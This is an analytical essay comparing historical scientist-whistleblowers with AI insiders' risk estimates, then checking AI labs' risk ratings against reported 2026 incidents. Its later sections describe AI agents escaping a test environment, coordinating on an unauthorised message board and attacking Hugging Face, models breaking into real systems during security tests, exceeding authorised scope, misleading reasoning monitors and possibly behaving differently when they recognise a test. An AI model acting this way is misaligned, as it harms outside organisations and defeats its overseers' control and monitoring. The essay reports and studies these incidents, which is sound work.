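In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins genes from different organisms. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique.

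About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. It began to relax them substantially in 1979 and had exempted most experiments within a few years.

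The epidemics and tumours that the scientists had feared did not appear. The precautions may have prevented them, so their absence alone doesn't show that the fear was exaggerated. Experiments provide better evidence. In 1979 government scientists reported that they had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and given the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the restrictions as a mistake. The insiders had overestimated the risk, but it was still reasonable to pause until someone had tested it.

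In December 2024, 38 scientists published a similar warning in Science, "Confronting risks of mirror life". Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

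Since then, the debate has largely been about where research should stop. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed whether to restrict earlier steps, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in cells. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, defended continuing that research, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Researchers can safely test parts of the warning, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but they would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to observe how it spreads.

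### Tobacco scientists who testified

Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied nicotine in rats for Philip Morris in the early 1980s. Their rats learned to press a lever to inject themselves with nicotine, a standard sign that a drug is addictive. A journal accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it and closed their laboratory in 1984. Confidentiality agreements kept them quiet until 1994, when the company released them from the agreements and they testified to Congress. Their results came before the Surgeon General's 1988 conclusion that nicotine is addictive, though outside researchers had already reported that monkeys would inject themselves with it.

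Jeffrey Wigand came from the health care industry to run research at Brown and Williamson in 1989, hoping to develop a safer cigarette. The company fired him in 1993. He then testified in a lawsuit and told the television programme 60 Minutes that its chief executive had lied to Congress by denying that he believed nicotine was addictive. The company sued him and gave reporters a 500-page dossier on his past. The Wall Street Journal found little evidence for many of the dossier's most serious claims.

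Wigand had been fired and may have had a grudge, but his account fits the memo in which the same company's lawyer had called nicotine addictive 30 years earlier. His testimony, like that of DeNoble and Mele, was valuable mainly as evidence that tobacco companies had concealed what they knew.

### What the warners had in common

Many of the scientists who warned about their own field were secure enough in their careers to do so. Franck had a Nobel Prize, Gofman had a professorship to return to, and Berg was an established professor. But security was neither necessary nor sufficient for speaking out. About 20 of the 70 people who signed Szilard's final petition were junior scientists or research assistants, and most eminent physicists on the bomb project signed nothing.

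Distance from the main task seems to have mattered more. By mid-1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble it. Oppenheimer opposed circulating the petition at Los Alamos. Gofman and Tamplin's job was to look for harm from radiation, so finding it was a success for them even if it embarrassed the Commission. DeNoble and Mele were likewise studying nicotine's effects, not selling cigarettes.

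The biologists were at the centre of their field, but they warned before anyone had a product to sell. Berg's colleagues asked for a pause in experiments that had barely begun, and Adamala gave up something that was probably at least a decade away. The tobacco scientists studied a product that was already very profitable, and they testified only after losing their jobs.

These patterns are suggestive, but they come from a handful of people remembered because they spoke out. To find out whether distance or security leads scientists to speak out, researchers would also need to know how many in similar positions had the same doubts and said nothing.

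### Why warnings don't give the share who agree

While Gofman was preparing his testimony to Congress, two Livermore scientists separately told him that they agreed with his calculations. When he asked for help, they said, in effect, that they would lose their jobs. Anyone counting public dissenters would have missed them, as Rotblat's colleagues missed him. Ten public warnings from a laboratory of 1,000 people could mean that ten people are worried or that 900 are. The same problem applies to AI employees' open letters and resignations, and to the rival statements scientists signed on gain-of-function research.

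The Chicago laboratory is unusual because it produced both petitions and a secret ballot. Compared with the ballot, the signatures overstated outright opposition to using the bomb and understated support for milder limits. Szilard's first petition, which opposed atomic attacks at that stage of the war, got 59 signatures, but only 19 of the 150 voters wanted no military use at all. His milder petition got 70 signatures, while 127 voters preferred something short of immediate full use. The petitions and the ballot covered slightly different questions, and the ballot left out some of the staff. But the ballot also let scientists support a demonstration without putting their names on a list that officials might keep.

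## What AI lab researchers and outside experts say about AI risk

People at frontier labs who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe usually give a figure at least as high as most outside experts do. Tobacco companies, by contrast, publicly described the danger of smoking as far lower than outside experts believed. The views of lab employees as a whole are harder to determine, because those who speak out are self-selected and the largest surveys of AI researchers probably reach too few lab staff.

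### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the longest series of surveys, writing to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 round gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the newest round, came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024.

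In the last two rounds, the main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By December 2024 the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

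The median's doubling from 5% to 10% probably exaggerates the change in opinion. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump that far when only a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. Of those researchers, 26% gave at least 25%.

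Small changes in wording also change the answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the version about AI advances in general and 10% for the version about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. A third version set a limit of 100 years and had a mean answer of 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls that figure "extinction risk", though the question also covered disempowerment.

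Wording affected the researchers' forecasts about timing even more. In the latest round, their median forecast was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the median date for a 50% chance was 2098.

It's also unclear whom the respondents represent. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received replies from about 10% of them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared an existential threat. If others refused for the same reason, the published estimates are too high. In its *FAQ*,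 AI Impacts answers a related criticism by noting that nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered questions mentioning extinction. This shows that few participants skipped those questions, but it gives no information about the researchers who never started the survey.

The sample also makes it hard to compare insiders with outsiders. AI Impacts takes its names from conferences where frontier labs publish less than they used to, so it thinks the survey under-represents lab researchers. The sample mostly measures outside opinion but includes an unknown number of insiders.

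Few surveys single out lab staff. Bensinger (2021), *Existential risk from AI survey results*, is a partial example. Bensinger questioned people working on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, and only 44 replied. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the danger very high. He acknowledged that respondents' knowledge of this might have influenced their answers, though he doubted the effect was large. The survey is now old, and it did not cover the engineers who make up much of a lab.

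Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises his results as a split between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Safety researchers at labs know the main safety ideas as well as anyone, so Field's findings suggest they are probably more worried than a typical AI professor. But the survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or whether worried people seek out the arguments.

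The newest survey is an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that over half favoured slowing or stopping such development.

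In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% preferred a slower pace, and an equal share preferred a faster one. Opinion may have shifted after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. However, the two surveys asked different questions and recruited people differently, and with 103 respondents the margin of error is about 10 points.

### Forecasters and expert panels

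In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Most of the superforecasters don't specialise in AI. The AI experts' median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, the figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was about 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%.

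The same experts gave a risk estimate four times as high for a less extreme disaster. Outside opinion is so divided that an insider who puts the risk at 5% is more worried than a typical superforecaster but less worried than the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
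| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

The institute now also runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Some of its results are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, and the institute corrected it after a reader objected. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". Someone who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. Portfolio reports that the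 median LEAP expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of the big labs do.

Panels that count smaller disasters give higher figures. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 specialists in late 2025, and the panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 on current trends. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, and a single hurricane can cost $100 billion. The panel also included people from industry, so its combined results can't show how insiders and outsiders differ.

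National security experts are more clearly outsiders. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most of those surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. The result doesn't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, since someone who put the risk at 1% could still find it intolerable.

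### What lab leaders and staff say

The heads of the labs have been open about the danger for years. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists risk estimates of 10 to 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10 to 30% from Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. Amodei gave the 25% in 2025 as the chance that things would go "really, really badly", which is much vaguer than extinction.

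Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, held this view in early 2015, months before he co-founded the company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an essay he wrote then, in which he suggested that a machine pursuing almost any goal might wipe people out by using the resources they need.

Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models behave as intended, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper summarized this as "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite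 safety risk*.

Former insiders are, if anything, more worried. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Paul Christiano, who led research on aligning AI with human intentions at OpenAI until 2021, told Chivers that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

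In 2023 Christiano published several probabilities, though lists often give his figure as 46% or about 50%. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22% chance that AI would take over, and a 20% chance that most people would die within those ten years. Someone could therefore pick a number to argue that insiders are more alarmed than outsiders, or less.

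### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

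Earlier letters attracted far fewer signatures. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the right to criticise their companies over risk, and The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous.

The share of staff who signed in 2026 depends on who counts as staff. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together employ well over 200,000 people, most of whom don't work on frontier AI. The 1,324 signatures would represent 13% of the people working on frontier models at the four companies if there were 10,000 of them, and about 4% if there were 30,000. Signers would be a minority in either case, though some who agreed with the letter presumably didn't sign, as with Szilard's petitions in 1945.

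Unlike Szilard, the signatories weren't defying their employers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that AI development might one day become so fast that the world would need to slow it, and that the company hoped to help develop the tools for doing so. Because the company and many senior executives were in favour, an employee risked little by signing and might even have felt some pressure to sign.

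The signatories also asked for less than some reports implied. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* describes the letter as a call for a slowdown, but according to Fortune (2026), they asked for the tools to slow down if that ever became necessary. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign that as readily as someone who put it at 50%. So the letter is good evidence that concern about AI risk is respectable inside the labs, but it doesn't show how high the signatories think the risk is.

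In a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for slower development and for independent evaluators to take part in testing models, according to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr. Altman said he agreed.

Neither of them offered to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a shared view among AI's leaders that no single lab can risk slowing down by itself. Irving disputes this. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. If he's right, the labs' conduct suggests less alarm than their leaders' words do. But a leader who believed that a less careful rival would take over might also carry on, so continued development doesn't tell us much about what leaders privately believe.

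### Resignations and interviews

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He said AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly backed the substance of this claim, though with a later date. Coxon also said the companies play down how powerful their systems may become. If the second claim is right, the labs' official statements understate what their staff believe. That would be only a mild version of what happened in tobacco, because Amodei has himself given a one-in-four chance of things going very badly.

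Others had left AI labs before Coxon, but not all for the same reason. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 because they had lost confidence in how it handled safety. Leike went straight to Anthropic, so his resignation is evidence of his view of OpenAI rather than of a belief that nobody should build advanced AI. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety at Anthropic, left in 2026 with a public warning. According to Down To Earth, Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over the possible use of its AI in "killer drones", which is a concern about how people will use AI rather than about losing control of it.

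After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nanda's and Irving's estimates come from this series. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

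SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also broadly shares Coxon's view. The interviews are useful for learning what particular people think and why they stay, but we can't average them.

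### Experts who think the danger is overstated

Some insiders have been just as open in dismissing the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Mustafa Suleyman called worries about existential risk a distraction in 2023, when he ran the AI company Inflection. Both statements predate the incidents of 2026. It is hard to judge how many lab employees agree with them, because an engineer who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to resign over it, sign a letter or give an interview.

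Outside experts disagree just as widely. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, puts the risk at 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, explained in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he usually said 10 to 20% to take account of other people's opinions. Sources therefore give his estimate as either 10 to 20% or about 50%.

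LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. LeCun stayed longest at a big technology company and was by far the least worried about AI, as we'd expect if working for such a company made people play down the danger. But Amodei, who runs a frontier lab, is more worried than LeCun, which suggests that frontier labs have the opposite effect, or at least that the effect isn't consistent.

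Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who work outside the AI labs, think people in these debates exaggerate the danger. In a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to notice and correct problems. They also object to putting any probability on extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a record of past AI extinctions or a tested theory from which to calculate the chance of one. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers.

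This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement. It matters less for finding out who is more worried, because two people who answer the same question can use numbers to compare their concern even if neither number is accurate.

### Comparing one insider with the surveyed researchers

Hubinger's estimate of over 10% was for extinction within ten years. The median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey also covered disempowerment and had no deadline, so to compare the two, we have to guess how much of a typical researcher's 10% refers to extinction within ten years.

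Suppose half of it is for extinction and a third of that falls within the next decade. The researcher's matching estimate would be:

10% × 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.7%

On these assumptions, Hubinger's estimate is about six times as high as the researcher's, and a researcher would have needed to answer more than 60% in the survey to match him. If nine-tenths of the researcher's answer is for extinction and two-thirds of that falls within the decade, the researcher's figure is 6% and the gap nearly disappears. These assumptions seem less plausible than the first set, because the same researchers gave only a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042.

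So the wording hides a gap here instead of creating one. The other possible explanation is a difference in who answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that put nearly the same question to people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60%, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023. Some of that difference could come from the two years between the surveys, a slight change in wording and the use of ranges instead of exact numbers. But much of it probably reflects who chooses to attend an event about existential risk.

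Hubinger chose to spend his career on AI risk, and he gave his estimate while publicly supporting a colleague who had resigned over it. Since the choice of audience may account for most of a tenfold gap at Harvard, it could easily account for a sixfold gap here. A safety researcher at a university might have given the same answer as Hubinger. His estimate shows that at least one well-informed insider sees far more danger than the typical published researcher, but it doesn't show that lab researchers generally see more danger than researchers elsewhere.

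A lab could find out what its staff think by asking all of them the AI Impacts question in an anonymous poll, much as Compton had the Chicago scientists polled in July 1945. It would need to report safety teams' answers separately from everyone else's, because most of the public estimates from insiders so far have come from those teams.

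## AI labs' risk assessments compared with outside tests and incidents

AI labs have generally rated the risk of their models causing a catastrophe as low or very low. No such catastrophe has happened, but that is only weak evidence that the ratings are right. The labs base their ratings on smaller claims, for example that safety tests would reveal a badly behaved model. The incidents of 2026 tested several of these claims, and some were wrong.

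### What a "very low" rating covers

Labs usually publish a system card that reports each new model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports covering all its models. It rates the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in words rather than numbers.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the sabotage risk from the models in use that summer "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026. It rated the risk from the more capable Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in training, monitoring and security that it would not consider acceptable for stronger models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed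 text. Because these ratings have no numbers attached, outsiders cannot tell how large that correction was.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still rated as "very low" the risk that a model's actions would substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Breaking into a company's computers is harmful but falls well short of that. Anthropic had seen Opus 5 try to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and judged that occasional behaviour of this kind, in pursuit of a task, was not a significant risk. A rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 attempts per million responses.

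### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents (models working on tasks by themselves) had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

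On 30 July, Anthropic followed with *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a partner company's misconfigured test environment left them connected. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

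| Date | What the lab concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version had broken into outside systems in January |
| Before July 2026 | OpenAI: its controls would keep agents under test off the internet | The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic: misalignment risk is very low | Six days later, it disclosed three incidents involving other Claude models |
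| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic: the three incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment | It withdrew this explanation on 9 September |
| August and September 2026 | Anthropic: misalignment risk is low, including for Opus 5.5 | No catastrophe so far |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | OpenAI shelved the planned October release, as Reuters reported, so there is no outcome to compare |

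### Which judgments the incidents contradict

The incidents don't contradict Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for Opus 5 if we take the rating literally. None of them came close to a global catastrophe, and Opus 5 wasn't involved in any of them. The models that were involved had been told to carry out simulated attacks, and their cybersecurity safeguards had been switched off.

But the rating applied to Anthropic's models in general, and it rested partly on company audits that had found nothing very alarming. Anthropic has since written that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no permitted solution. This was an omitted pathway, like the upper part of Castle Bravo's cloud. Finding it weakens the argument that a catastrophe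 is very unlikely, though it doesn't mean that one is likely.

Anthropic responded much as Ord and colleagues' formula suggests. In August it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It kept that rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explained there that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but that it had raised the rating because it had become less sure of them.

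A less publicised problem directly contradicts an assumption behind Anthropic's low rating for chemical and biological weapons. The rating depends partly on classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Mythos Preview ran without its biological classifiers for about two weeks through one access path. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and there may have been no harm. A breach of a company's computers during a security test is not as directly connected to the misalignment rating.

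Anthropic's first explanation of the July incidents was also wrong, or at least too generous. It said the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, which is what the models had written in their reasoning. Researchers later reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own words. The first explanation was more convenient for a company selling these models. But Anthropic published the evidence against it within six weeks, whereas American officials never prominently corrected Strauss's claim that a change of wind had caused Bravo's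 fallout.

The company did better at ranking its models. It had called Opus 5 its most aligned model, ahead of Mythos 5. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5. A 30% rate is not reassuring, though the models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

OpenAI made a mistake about containment despite having evidence of a problem. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In this case, insiders had better information than anyone outside the company, but this didn't prevent the attack.

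OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but the attack came from a research environment with reduced safeguards. It is also easier to detect an attack after studying it. Anthropic ran a similar check on new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation misled them.

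OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that internal tests can find a problem and change a company's plans. It doesn't show whether OpenAI judged the danger correctly, because nobody will see what the model would have done after release.

### What outside evaluators found

The most detailed outside reviews come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticised the reasons for them. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected it had missed more.

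In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too crude to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. After seeing Anthropic's planned revisions, METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had no remaining objection to how the company presented the evidence.

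METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before release and concluded that it probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, which again matched Anthropic's view. METR suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model helped them when they said it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic itself had estimated that research overall sped up by less than a factor of two.

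The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, depends less on the companies for money, though it still needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. It tested Opus 5 for Anthropic's system card, then reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. This made it harder to blame such behaviour mainly on misconfigured test environments, as Anthropic had done five days earlier.

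### Who granted access and who paid

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, notes in the same report that OpenAI set the period to be studied, 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for fixing the problem were out of scope, according to METR's summary in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

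METR took no payment from OpenAI, which is its standard policy, so money is an unlikely source of bias. METR also said that, apart from exceptions it marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. But the scope of METR's review is a serious limitation, because the warning signs came before 7 July and only OpenAI has described them in detail. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists the questions that remained open, including why OpenAI didn't stop the test when it discovered the message board.

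Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the company's four incidents than for METR's test of Mythos 5.1. The agreement for the investigation runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. For the test, METR had ten working days of access to the model and relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

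Outside scrutiny helped even before METR began its investigation. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It came across the transcripts containing a fourth only while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is good evidence that incidents like these are rare, though Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan's first stage had flagged.

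### How the outsiders' own judgments fared

METR's March review of Opus 4.6 looks both better and worse in hindsight. It was right that Anthropic had probably missed some misbehaviour, since an early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test in January. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about that incident at the time. But METR also said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That was still true, because the January incident happened before public use, in a test.

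A critic who had only the public documents came to a similar view before the July disclosures. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argued that Anthropic's reassurance in places went further than its evidence. The essay did not claim that the model was unsafe, so the incidents support its criticism but do not establish how large the risk is.

The attack surprised other outsiders too. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled her account of it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had spent years thinking about how AI systems might escape human control, so she was about as well prepared as an outsider could be.

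Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to score than forecasts of catastrophe, and outside experts have underestimated AI's progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave an 8.6% chance and superforecasters a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The institute has since found that the median expert on its newer panel also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

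People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about the risk of extinction. But people who expect AI to improve slowly have less reason to worry about it soon, so these errors probably made outsiders' estimates of near-term risk too low. If METR is right about the productivity survey, lab staff may have overestimated how useful AI is.

### Internal papers from the labs

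Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it over its move towards profit. The lawsuit, Musk v. OpenAI, has made some of the founders' early emails public. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Altman had publicly expressed his fear of advanced AI a few months earlier, so the email is not evidence that he was hiding it.

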